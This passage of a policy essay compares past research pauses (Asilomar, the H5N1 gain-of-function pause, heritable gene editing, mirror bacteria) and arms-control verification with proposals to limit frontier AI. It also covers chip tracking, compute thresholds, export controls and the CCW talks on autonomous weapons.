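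That is a fair answer about gene therapy and genetically modified food, but a weaker one about weapons. The Soviet Union was setting up its secret biological weapons programme at about the same time, in breach of the Biological Weapons Convention. Commercial interest in gene cloning also came early. Stanford applied for a patent on it in November 1974, during the moratorium, and Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, traces the fear and excitement about cloning to experiments by two graduate students in Berg's laboratory.

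The narrow agenda probably made agreement possible, since the biologists could agree on how to contain a bacterium but might never have agreed on patents or weapons. An AI conference with an equally narrow agenda would cover laboratory accidents and leave out deliberate misuse and competition between companies, which account for much of the worry about AI.

Berg doubted that the Asilomar model would work for later controversies such as stem cells and genetically modified crops. One reason he gave was that economic self-interest and entrenched opposition now surround such issues, whereas the scientists in 1975 had agreed before opposition hardened.

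### The bird flu pause

The H5N1 bird flu virus had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread from person to person. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, created versions that spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as stand-ins for humans. A US advisory board urged the journals *Science* and *Nature* to leave out details that might help a terrorist.

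In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other researchers announced a 60-day pause. According to Epstein (2025), in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, the pause covered work likely to make H5N1 more transmissible in mammals and experiments with the live viruses that already spread between ferrets. The researchers extended the pause to a year in total, and there were no reports of a breach.

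In *Transmission studies resume for avian flu*, Fouchier, García-Sastre and colleagues (2013) say they paused their research to allow time to explain its benefits, describe their safety measures and let governments review their policies. They did not promise to stop if the risks proved too great. The advisory board changed its mind in March 2012, and both papers appeared in full during the pause.

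In January 2013 the researchers declared that they had met their aims in some countries and nearly met them in others. In their letter, MDedge reported, they told colleagues not to restart work in countries whose governments had not yet decided on conditions for it. This kept American work on hold, and CIDRAP's *Research moratorium on modified H5N1 viruses ends* (2013) reports that Kawaoka had to wait. Fouchier planned to resume, within weeks, the part of his research that the NIH did not fund.

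The molecular biologist Richard Ebright called the decision to end the pause "premature and irresponsible" because no independent body had weighed the risks against the benefits. An editorial in *Nature* also regretted the lack of an independent assessment. Their complaint seems justified, because the people who decided that the pause had achieved its purpose were the scientists who wanted to resume the research.

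### Pauses by the US government

The White House ordered the next pause in October 2014, after US government laboratories that year had shipped live anthrax by mistake, found forgotten vials of smallpox and contaminated a mild flu virus with H5N1. The government stopped funding experiments that could reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or more transmissible through the air, in mammals. People often call this gain-of-function research, although biologists use the term for any change that gives an organism a new or enhanced property. Agencies could exempt work that was "urgently necessary" for public health or national security.

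The health department had funded the bird flu experiments. Its pause lasted until December 2017, when it adopted a system for reviewing proposals for such work. The pause remained in force for any agency without one.

Defining the dangerous work was difficult. The pause applied to particular viruses, but in 2016 government advisers recommended judging experiments by what they were likely to produce instead. Some researchers objected that nobody can know a pathogen's properties before making it. Epstein replies that a rule meant to prevent dangerous experiments has to rely on forecasts, because it makes no sense to complete an experiment in order to decide whether to allow it.

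He is right, but forecasts are easy to dispute. The NIH decided that the pause did not cover coronavirus experiments it funded in Wuhan, China, and American politicians were still arguing about that decision years later. The health department reviewed only four projects in the seven years after 2017. In a survey, 63 of the 361 biosafety professionals who answered the question said their institutions did work that might qualify for review. Either many of them misunderstood the definition or most of the relevant work escaped review.

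President Trump ordered a new halt in May 2025. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, reports that 40 projects remain suspended. About half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. A permanent policy followed in July 2026 (United States Government, 2026). It bars federal money for research on any pathogen if the research could seriously harm society and falls into one of seven categories, such as making the pathogen more transmissible or reviving an extinct one. Violators can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

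The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter oversight, thinks the policy is so vague that it could be too lax or too strict. The American Society for Microbiology objects that the policy will make the country less able to respond to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. The policy does not ban privately funded research, and such a ban would require further legal action. But universities that take federal money must report any such privately funded work every year.

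### The gene-edited twins

Heritable gene editing changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm in a way that later generations can inherit. In 2015, soon after a technique called CRISPR made gene editing cheap, a group of scientists that included Berg and David Baltimore, another Asilomar organiser, urged colleagues not to try heritable editing in people. That December, an international summit in Washington concluded that going ahead would be irresponsible until scientists had resolved the safety questions and society broadly agreed it was appropriate, but the summit did not appoint anyone to decide when society had agreed.

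In November 2018, He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. He had worked in secret, but several foreign scientists knew of his plans and gave no public warning. A Chinese court found that he had forged ethics documents and sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally. China later made implanting edited embryos a crime.

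Other scientists condemned He's experiment, and a summit in 2023 still considered heritable editing unacceptable, so the norm survived a breach. This is somewhat reassuring when each breach harms a few people, but a single breach involving a pandemic virus could cause a catastrophe.

### Mirror bacteria

Many of the molecules of life come in two forms that mirror each other, like left and right hands, as Cara explains in *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (2026). All known organisms use the same form of each basic type of molecule. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite form of each, so immune systems and antibiotics might not work against it.

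In December 2024 a group of scientists, some of whom had worked towards mirror cells themselves, wrote in *Science* that nobody should create one. They made an exception only if "compelling evidence" emerged that mirror life would not be extraordinarily dangerous, according to Common Dreams, and asked funders not to support the work. GMWatch quotes their estimate that the ability to create mirror life was at least a decade away. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Kalra, Nicotra and colleagues, 2026) gives a range of ten to 30 years.

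Scientific bodies have responded faster than governments:

- **Researchers.** In February 2025, at another meeting at Asilomar, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement against creating mirror life unless research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks. Scientists who helped organise the appeal wrote in Think Global Health that they knew of nobody still pursuing it.
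- **International bodies.** UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*. The UN's scientific advisory board warned in March 2026 that the ability to make mirror life was growing, as BBC Science Focus reports, because laboratories had already built several of the parts.
- **Funders.** Britain's main public research funder added the topic to its guidance on research that people might misuse. The American policy of July 2026 goes further and bars federal money for creating mirror organisms. It generally allows purely computational work, including the design of new organisms.
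- **Legislatures.** As of September 2026, according to Huxiu, no government had banned the research by law.

The Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommends starting with an international code of conduct and voluntary commitments by scientists and funders, then moving towards regulation. Slides published by the National Academies suggest monitoring who buys short strands of mirror DNA. In a survey of people likely to conduct or regulate such work, reported in *A New Social Compact to Grapple with Mirror Life* (2025), only 27 per cent supported prohibiting research aimed at mirror organisms, while 31 per cent opposed a ban and 42 per cent were unsure. But 80 per cent thought governments should already be considering how to govern such research.

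### Why the pauses held, and whether AI is similar

Five conditions seem to have helped. The table gives a rough judgement of how far each applied to the pauses that researchers themselves called, and whether it applies to frontier models.

| Condition | Recombinant DNA | Bird flu | Heritable editing | Mirror bacteria | Frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few laboratories able to do the work | Yes | Yes | No | None able yet | Yes |
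| Public funders who could withhold money | Yes | Yes | In part | Yes | No |
| Small immediate profit | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| A defined experiment to avoid | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not yet |
| An agreed condition for resuming | Yes | Vague | Vague | Yes, in outline | No |

Heritable editing is the only case with a known breach, so there is little evidence about which conditions matter most. The case suggests that a clear line and small profits are not enough to prevent a breach. He Jiankui needed only inexpensive tools and the help of a fertility clinic, and no funder could have stopped him.

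Only a handful of companies can afford to train a frontier AI model, so a pause would need few of them to agree, at least until training becomes cheaper. But those companies can profit from a model without publishing how they trained it, so they lack the academic biologist's reason not to cheat, which is the need to publish.

Frontier AI companies get most of their money from investors and customers, so public funders cannot stop them by cancelling grants. Governments would need new laws or other leverage, such as control over chips. American biosecurity policy still has the same gap for privately funded research, despite more than a decade of revisions.

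Profit is probably the biggest difference between biology and AI here, as Berg's doubts about repeating Asilomar would lead us to expect. A flu laboratory that paused lost perhaps a year of publications, while an AI company that stopped alone could lose its customers to a rival, and its investors would object.

The pause applied to a defined experiment, and a virologist told not to make H5N1 spread between mammals knows what to avoid. Developers train AI models for general ability, so a dangerous skill may arrive along with many useful ones. A limit on compute would be clear, but compute measures the size of the training run, not the danger of the resulting model. A limit on dangerous abilities would face the objection that virologists raised, that nobody knows exactly what the work will produce until it is done.

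Berg's group promised a conference on how the paused research could resume, and scientists there proposed using weakened bacteria as a safeguard. AI researchers have not agreed on what evidence would show that a more powerful model is safe. Containment is also less useful for AI, because companies build models to sell to the public, whereas most recombinant bacteria of the 1970s never had to leave the laboratory.

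Another argument against pausing is that someone else will do the work anyway. Flu researchers could say that nature might produce a transmissible H5N1, so it was better to study one first. The American government accepted this reasoning in its 2013 rules but used it to set a limit. It would fund the creation of an enhanced bird flu virus only if the virus could have evolved naturally. Epstein calls this the "No Blue Sky" principle and thinks it is the most important of the rules. Mirror bacteria would not qualify, since there is no sign that nature makes them. AI developers make much the same argument about their competitors, although competitors, unlike nature, can agree to stop.

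Mirror life is a stronger precedent than Asilomar for AI systems that nobody can yet build. The scientists acted before anyone could make a mirror cell, so no company had a product to protect and few careers depended on going ahead. They could also give up mirror cells and keep most of the benefits, because mirror proteins may make useful drugs and don't require living mirror cells. It would be easier to get AI companies to renounce a type of system none of them is close to building than to halt the models they already sell.

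Biologists have given up very little so far by holding back from mirror life, however, and we will learn whether their restraint lasts only when someone is able to make a mirror cell. The useful research on mirror molecules is bringing that moment closer. The same problem is more acute in AI, because each new model earns money and helps its developer build the next one. AI also has no obvious point, like the step from a mirror protein to a living cell, at which everyone could agree to stop.

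## Whether other countries could check compliance

Armies and AI companies, unlike academic biologists, can benefit from work they keep secret, so rival governments would need a way to check whether everyone was complying with a limit on AI.

### What inspectors learn by accident

Governments spent about $2.7 trillion on their armed forces in 2016, and they could save a great deal by agreeing to arm less. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that such agreements are uncommon because inspections thorough enough to rule out secret cheating would also reveal too much else. Someone who searches a military base for forbidden missiles also finds out how to attack the base. By this account, the fear of cheating is only part of the explanation, since a government could prove its honesty by letting inspectors go wherever they liked.

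They set out the argument as a bargaining model, in which one state might arm and another watches it. A deal without inspectors can hold if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

In this formula, τ is the chance that the watching state detects a secret attempt to arm, and λ is the chance that the attempt succeeds within one period. S is the total the two sides save by avoiding an arms race or a war. G is how much better off the cheating state would be with the weapon than under punishment, k is the cost of the attempt, and δ, a number below 1, discounts the future. The left side is what the cheating state stands to lose, and the right side is what it expects to gain.

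This example of the formula uses invented numbers and leaves out δ. An attempt costs 1, succeeds one time in ten and puts savings of 10 at risk. If the weapon is worth 30 to the cheat, the watching state has to detect at least 11 per cent of attempts. If the weapon is worth 60, it has to detect 44 per cent. If AI was expected to give its owner a decisive advantage, a limit on it would therefore need very close monitoring.

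When spies and satellites cannot detect enough, the state that might arm has to admit inspectors. More openness makes cheating easier to detect, but it also improves the inspecting state's prospects in a war. Beyond some point, the inspecting state would do better to exploit what it had learned than to keep the deal. An agreement is possible only if inspections can reveal enough to expose cheating without making the inspected state unsafe. The model implies that if inspections revealed nothing of military use, some deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat.

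In Coe and Vaynman's most striking case, Iraq had suspended its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors because it believed the United States would use their findings to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections therefore never reassured other countries, and the United States invaded in 2003. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections of its forces for fear of exposing their weaknesses. Limits on battleships avoided this problem because spies could count the ships.

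The arms races in the study account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. This suggests that the problem was common, but a few selected cases are not enough to establish how often it was the main obstacle to arms control.

How hard it is to check compliance also depends on which activity a treaty limits. Inspectors can monitor the few large plants that produce plutonium and enriched uranium. If a treaty allowed production and banned only turning the material into weapons, inspectors would have to search many military bases for a small activity that resembles ordinary explosives testing. For AI, this suggests looking for a step in development that is large, slow and hard to disguise.

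### Telling military uses from civilian ones

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) uses two variables to explain why the problem is worse for some dual-use technologies than for others. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military uses from civilian ones, and it determines how closely inspectors have to look. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology, and it determines how many unrelated secrets inspectors might see. The table gives examples from the 24 technologies the paper covers.

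| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles since 1970: states agreed on limits | Warships and aircraft: states agreed on limits but restricted inspections or did without them |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear technology: states agreed on limits and accepted intrusive inspections | Biotechnology since 1953, satellites since 1970, cyber weapons: states agreed on very little |

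Nuclear inspectors have to go inside an enrichment plant to check what it is producing, but a nuclear site reveals little about a country's tanks, aircraft or other industries. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal nuclear trade secrets, but they mentioned no danger to the rest of the country's defences.

Biotechnology has been in what Vaynman and Volpe call the "dead zone" since the rise of molecular biology in the 1950s. Its military and civilian uses look alike, and it is used so widely across the economy that inspectors could learn many companies' secrets. The Biological Weapons Convention is the only agreement Vaynman and Volpe found in the dead zone, and it has no inspectors. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) notes that the United States rejected a proposal to verify compliance with the convention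 because of concerns about proprietary information.

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone too, because the signs of a system's purpose are in its code, and states will hesitate to show code that might also reveal how their other weapons and products work. They conclude that efforts to control AI will meet "insurmountable challenges".

That conclusion goes beyond the study's evidence. The study covers weapons and the vehicles that carry them, and it deliberately leaves out both components, such as microprocessors, and technologies that only improve other weapons. AI is mostly a technology of that kind, and a treaty on AI might well limit microprocessors.

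The study also shows that technologies can move between categories. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on long-range missiles, but the Soviets used the same boosters and launch sites for missiles and spacecraft. The Americans asked to inspect both, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s the missiles stood in underground silos, and the space rockets were larger and looked different. The Americans dropped their demand for inspections, and the two countries agreed on limits.

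If a limit applied to the size of every training run, military or civilian, inspectors would have to measure each run but would not need to know its purpose. However, the limit would also stop valuable civilian work. Inspections could still expose secrets, since a data centre may hold the confidential work of many companies and perhaps of an army.

### Weapons that differ only in their software

AI weapons are especially hard to inspect. Scharre and Lamberth point out that a "smart" bomb or missile may look exactly like a "dumb" one. An inspector might see the cameras on a drone but not the program that controls how it responds to the images. Even an inspector who read the program would know only what it did that day, because the owner could later install a different one on the whole fleet, far faster than a country could build new missiles. Scharre and Lamberth consider four responses: inspecting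 the systems anyway, limiting physical features, regulating behaviour, and limiting compute.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates on-site inspection of data centres as possible now, but inspections are labour-intensive and cannot provide continuous monitoring. The strictest audits, which would include destructive tests of sample hardware and continuous checks for deception, are not yet feasible.

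Older treaties dealt with the gaps between inspections in ways that do not suit software. Chemical weapons inspectors can demand entry to a suspect site at 12 hours' notice, but an army might need less time than that to replace a program. Under the START I treaty, American and Soviet inspectors stayed at certain missile facilities around the clock and checked every vehicle big enough to carry a missile, but a software update doesn't have to leave a site by vehicle. Scharre and Lamberth think continuous monitoring of software, or hardware with the limits built in, might eventually solve this, and they regard inspection as a weak solution until then.

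A treaty could instead limit features that are easy to see and hard to change, such as size, range or payload. If governments feared swarms of small drones that hunt people, they could ban all small armed drones, however simple their software. Cold War treaties similarly banned whole classes of missile, whether or not they carried nuclear warheads. But a drone ban would also take away simple drones, so armies would give up much more than the feature that worried people.

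Recent proposals apply the same idea to chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight plans for verifying international AI agreements. (A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the main type of chip used for AI.) Five would restrict how fast chips can exchange data, because training a frontier model requires thousands of them to work closely together. But researchers are learning to train models over slower connections, which would weaken such a restriction.

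Rules on behaviour avoid the need to look inside a machine. States could agree on how an uncrewed warship must act near other ships, or what warning an armed robot must give before it fires, while each writes its own software. Vaynman and Volpe also recommend managing behaviour when a technology is in the dead zone, but accept that governments could then respond to a violation only after the damage was done. These rules also fail where outsiders cannot observe the behaviour, as when software advises a government on using nuclear weapons.

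*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 possible ways to check that the people who build AI are obeying limits on research, including methods for finding secret projects and for monitoring organisations already known to do high-risk work. Verifying such limits would probably be harder than watching a ship, since an important experiment may leave little outward trace.

### Finding and counting the chips

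Limiting compute looks the most promising of the four responses for frontier models, because training them takes specialised chips and a lot of electricity. It does little about a weapon that runs on its own small chip. Koopmanschap and Barten divide verification into tracking new chips, monitoring the chips in declared data centres, and finding undeclared chips.

New chips are the easiest to track because few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all the most advanced processors, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build, and three firms make the high-speed memory that AI chips need. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) counts fewer than 20 facilities that fabricate cutting-edge AI chips. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to a registered data centre, and if tracking failed,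 governments could halt production.

In declared data centres, inspectors could install cameras, measure power use and network traffic, and rerun samples of the work a company reports. Some researchers are developing ways for a company to prove what its chips computed without revealing the model. These methods could ease the conflict that Coe and Vaynman describe, because inspectors would learn the size of a training run and little else. But in June 2025 Scher and Thiergart expected secure tracking devices built into the chips to be at least two years away. If inspectors still had doubts, they could have the building's power switched off.

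Undeclared chips are the hardest part of compliance to check, because smaller sites are harder to spot. Researchers use Nvidia's H100 as a yardstick and convert other chips to "H100-equivalents" by their peak operations per second, as ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains. About 10,000 H100s draw roughly 10 megawatts and need a cooling plant that looks out of place on such a small building. A site with 1,000 can use the same sort of cooling equipment as a hospital or hotel, and 100 fit in a shipping container.

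In a test that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, a program for recognising data centres found every one in the sample above 10 megawatts but missed all four below that size. This is only one study, and intelligence agencies may do better, but nobody in the test was trying to hide a data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten think it would be difficult to conceal even 100,000 H100-equivalents, but they cannot rule it out.

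Sales records help to narrow the search for hidden chips. Public information links 15.7 million of the world's roughly 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators could trace many of the rest, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. These chips matter mainly at the start of an agreement, because the hidden stock could not grow if inspectors tracked every chip made after that.

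Their analysis is purely technical, however. It leaves out the legal and commercial obstacles, and how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. It shows that thorough monitoring of large data centres could work if governments allowed it, but not that either country would admit foreign inspectors to a building where its army also trains models.

### A threshold that shrinks

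A limit on compute also becomes harder to verify over time, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing. Suppose a dangerous model takes 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train and the developer allows 100 days. The data centre has to perform about 5.8 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, which takes about 145,000 chips if each sustains 4 × 10¹⁴. At 1.4 kilowatts each, the chips draw about 200 megawatts, and a satellite would easily spot the site.

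Now suppose that better methods cut the requirement to a third each year.

| Years from now | Chips needed | Power (megawatts) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 145,000 | 200 |
| 1 | 48,000 | 68 |
| 2 | 16,000 | 23 |
| 3 | 5,400 | 7.5 |

By the third year the site uses less than 10 megawatts, the level below which satellite detection becomes unreliable.

The inputs are assumptions, but most of them have little effect on the conclusion. Koopmanschap and Barten's figures imply about one kilowatt per H100, not 1.4, which would lower the starting power to 145 megawatts and make the site slightly harder to find. The rate of progress has a larger effect. The number of chips required would stay above 10,000 for almost four years if it only halved each year, but for about 14 months if it fell tenfold each year. Newer chips also do more computing per watt, so a 10-megawatt building can hold more computing power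 every year.

Some proposed limits are already below what satellites can reliably detect. Koopmanschap and Barten list the amount of computation above which each plan would ban training. Two plans set the limit at 10²⁷ operations, which would take about 290,000 of the chips in the example running for 100 days. A third sets it at 10²⁵, which would take 2,900 chips over the same period. The strictest plan, the draft treaty on superintelligence that cites American encryption controls as a precedent, sets it at 10²⁴, or about 290 chips, and would monitor any group with more computing power than 16 H100s.

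If training methods are improving quickly, a low limit on computing power is a sensible precaution, because developers will need less of it to build equally capable models. But inspectors could not find every building that held a few hundred chips, so verifying a low limit would depend almost entirely on tracking the chips themselves. A high limit is easier to verify now, but developers may soon be able to build the models it was meant to prevent without exceeding it.

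Nuclear inspectors face this problem to a much lesser degree, because physics sets the minimum amount of plutonium or enriched uranium a bomb needs. Even the critics who want the IAEA to lower its figure for plutonium would cut it by a factor of only about eight. AI developers in the example above would cut their requirement by a factor of nine in two years.

Governments could try to slow the decline by restricting research into more efficient training. They would then have to verify limits on ideas as well as chips, and ideas are much easier to hide.

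### How governments control chips now

No treaty limits AI chips, but the United States has restricted exports of them to China since October 2022. These controls are a form of nonproliferation and do not require China's consent. They work because so few companies can make advanced chips. In 2020 the United States had already cut off Huawei, a Chinese telecommunications company, from chips made in Taiwan. It could do this because the factories used American equipment.

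Many AI chips have reached China anyway. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total computing power. Indictments and press investigations point to nearly 300,000, and the rest is an allowance for undetected smuggling.

Trade records support the same conclusion. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion in computer server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion in server exports to China.

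The middle estimate is more than four times the number of chips in the worked example, although the smuggled chips are presumably scattered among many buyers. A treaty would not necessarily be evaded on the same scale. The United States has been trying to keep chips out of a country that wants them and does not admit its inspectors, whereas under a treaty China would have agreed to declare its chips and let others count them. But the smuggling does show that border controls alone cannot produce a reliable register.

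American policy has also changed direction more than once. In January 2026 the government began to consider, case by case, sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's H200, the H100's successor. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that the change could allow exports of up to a million chips.

Chinese companies had been getting around the export controls by renting American chips in other countries' data centres instead of importing them. In November the Commerce Department bureau that runs the controls announced a rule to stop this (BIS 2026).

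The rule took effect on 19 November. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), suppliers now need a licence to provide advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to give "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it handles. That is about 760 H100s, which score just under 16,000 each. Sites that share work over a network count as one. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

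The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the US government sees a higher risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if they file monthly reports (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). The United States may punish countries that tolerate evasion, for example by restricting imports from them.

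The threshold of about 760 chips is far below the size that satellites can reliably find, so enforcement will depend on what suppliers know about their customers and on companies' own records. The rule also covers who rents the chips, not what they compute, so an American or European company could use the same data centre to train a model of any size.

Export controls could still provide some of what a treaty would need, such as records of who bought which chips and experience in tracing them. But they give China no way to check what American companies are doing, and a reciprocal limit would have to let each side check the other. The controls may also undermine the concentrated manufacturing that chip tracking depends on. Scharre and Lamberth warned in 2022 that a country cut off from a vital technology will work harder to make its own. If China succeeded, inspectors would also have to monitor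 its chip factories, which would require its permission.

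## Testing the precedents on autonomous weapons and other military AI

Limits on chips would do little to restrict autonomous weapons, because a drone can find and attack a target with one small onboard processor. Governments have instead tried to agree on rules for the weapons themselves, mostly through the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose members banned blinding lasers in 1995.

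### From 2013 to the first agreed text

In 2013, CCW members asked their chairperson to call an informal meeting of experts on autonomous weapons. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* records three such meetings between 2014 and 2016, after which members set up a Group of Governmental Experts to continue the work. The group later agreed on 11 guiding principles but no rules.

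In November 2023, members decided that the group should continue (United Nations, *Final report*, 2025). They asked it to agree on the "elements" of an instrument, without deciding whether it would be a binding treaty or a set of guidelines. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, wrote a draft in 2024 and revised it over the next two years. By September 2025, 42 states were ready to start negotiating from his draft, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of governmental experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025).

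The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings in three years. AFP's account, carried as Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), presents it as a definition of the weapons and a first step towards treaty talks. In den Bosch summarised the contents at a preparatory meeting the following week. By his account in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a machine-made transcript, members had agreed on:

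- a description of lethal autonomous weapons
- a statement that the laws of war apply to them
- a requirement for "control and human judgment" to make sure that their use is lawful
- ways to reduce risk at each stage of a system's life, on the principle that people must be able to understand its likely effects
- measures on responsibility and accountability

Some governments weakened the text before they accepted it. At the same meeting, Austria complained that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been lost. *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold 2026), by a writer for the advocacy group Lex International, mainly blames the United States and Russia. Panama regretted the lack of practical guidance on how to exercise human control. France wanted more on testing, on legal reviews of modified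 systems, and on how far a system may change its own mission settings.

### The conference of November 2026

The next decision was up to the Seventh Review Conference, a meeting of all 128 CCW members in Geneva. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027, ending with a draft protocol, which would be a binding addition to the convention. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador due to chair the relevant committee, proposed a slower version with 15 days in each of two years (Løvold 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

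| | Seven states' proposal | Schialer's proposal | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Negotiate a protocol | Negotiate a protocol | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |
| Deadline | 2027 | 2028 | 2028 |
| Legally binding | Yes | Yes | Undecided |

On 16 November, Russia blocked the conference's opening session in a dispute over the European Union's right to speak. In *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026), Tariq Rauf, a former head of verification policy at the IAEA, says that members never formally adopted an agenda and spent the whole week in informal talks.

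They reached a deal early on Saturday 21 November. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that Russia had refused to accept the word "negotiate". According to Rauf, it also insisted on dropping the words "prohibitions and restrictions". The legal news site Jurist says the expert group will spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an instrument, then recommend whether members should adopt it as a binding protocol or a non-binding framework.

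The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador presided over the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, called the outcome a significant step forward. Its press release, quoted in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026), describes a mandate to start drafting an instrument to regulate the use of these weapons. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that members had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules (ICRC, 2026).

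The Swiss have a point, since the group must now produce a document, not just a list of what one might contain. But the opponents gave up very little, because any member can still block the text or, if the group agrees on one, its adoption as a treaty.

### How many states want a treaty

Campaigners and journalists cite several different totals for the states in favour, and the totals measure different things.

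| States | What they did | Occasion |
|---|---|---|
| 163 | Voted for a resolution urging the CCW to begin negotiations on "an instrument" | UN General Assembly committee, 29 October 2026 |
| 130 | Signalled support for a new treaty at some point | Running count cited by Løvold |
| 98 | Supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one | Review conference, November 2026 |
| 42 | Declared themselves ready to negotiate from the chair's draft | Expert group, September 2025 |

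The General Assembly committee's vote was the most lopsided. Only the United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against the resolution, while nine countries abstained. But a country could vote for "an instrument" and still prefer a non-binding one, so the states counted in Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* do not necessarily support a treaty.

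The figure of 98 is a better guide to that, although it comes from the campaign itself. Stop Killer Robots' headline is *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, but Jurist describes the 98 as either supporting such an instrument or being open to negotiating one, so some of them may still be undecided.

### What the main governments want

**Russia** opposes new restrictions. At the preparatory meeting in September, its delegate saw no convincing case for preventive limits or bans, and argued that autonomous weapons could reduce civilian harm in war. He accepted that humans should control the weapons but wanted each state to decide how. Russia also wants the CCW to remain the only forum for the subject and the expert group to remain a place for discussion.

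**The United States** prefers voluntary norms. Its delegate praised the September text and asked for more time to work out how existing law applies, through smaller technical groups and voluntary exchanges about each country's practice. The tone was more constructive than Russia's, but its proposal would also postpone any binding rule.

**China** spoke briefly in September, supporting the "continuous development of rules" within the CCW and a mandate acceptable to everyone. Its position has long been hard to classify. In a 2022 working paper it favoured banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, but described them so narrowly that few armies would want one. For example, it described them as impossible to stop once activated.

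**The European powers** disagree about the next mandate. France told the September meeting that it could be for negotiations, but that France would accept whatever could win consensus. Britain did not ask for a treaty and wanted a mandate that built on the September text. Switzerland aimed for a binding instrument, perhaps combined with political commitments. Austria went furthest and warned that another mandate merely to talk would solve nothing.

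India asked the others not to stigmatise the technology and reminded them that countries face different threats. Those differences reasonably explain why the talks are stuck. Most of the governments pressing hardest for a treaty do not expect to fight a major war soon, while several of those resisting it are fighting or preparing for one.

### The Red Cross proposal and the case against it

Since 2021, the Red Cross has proposed a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons whose effects their users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, as well as those designed or used to attack people. Armies could keep other autonomous weapons but would have to limit the types of target, the area and length of an operation, and the use of such weapons where civilians are present. A person would have to be able to supervise the weapon and switch it off in time.

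Russia's reply that existing law is enough has some merit. The laws of war already forbid attacks that fail to distinguish soldiers from civilians or are likely to do excessive harm to civilians, whatever the weapon. Using an autonomous weapon that can't meet those standards is therefore already illegal, and banning one that can might take away a weapon that is more accurate than a frightened soldier.

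Supporters of a treaty answer that governments wrote these laws for human decisions. An officer who orders an attack has to judge whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive, and can't do so without knowing what the weapon will strike and when. The main disagreement is over whether an officer can make that judgement in advance, when switching the weapon on. That seems plausible for a gun that shoots down missiles over an empty sea, but much less so for a drone that searches a city for hours.

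The argument that existing law suffices would also have applied to blinding lasers, yet states thought a separate ban worthwhile in 1995 even though general law already forbade needless suffering. Russia could fairly respond that a laser is a particular device, while autonomy is a function that engineers can add to almost any weapon.

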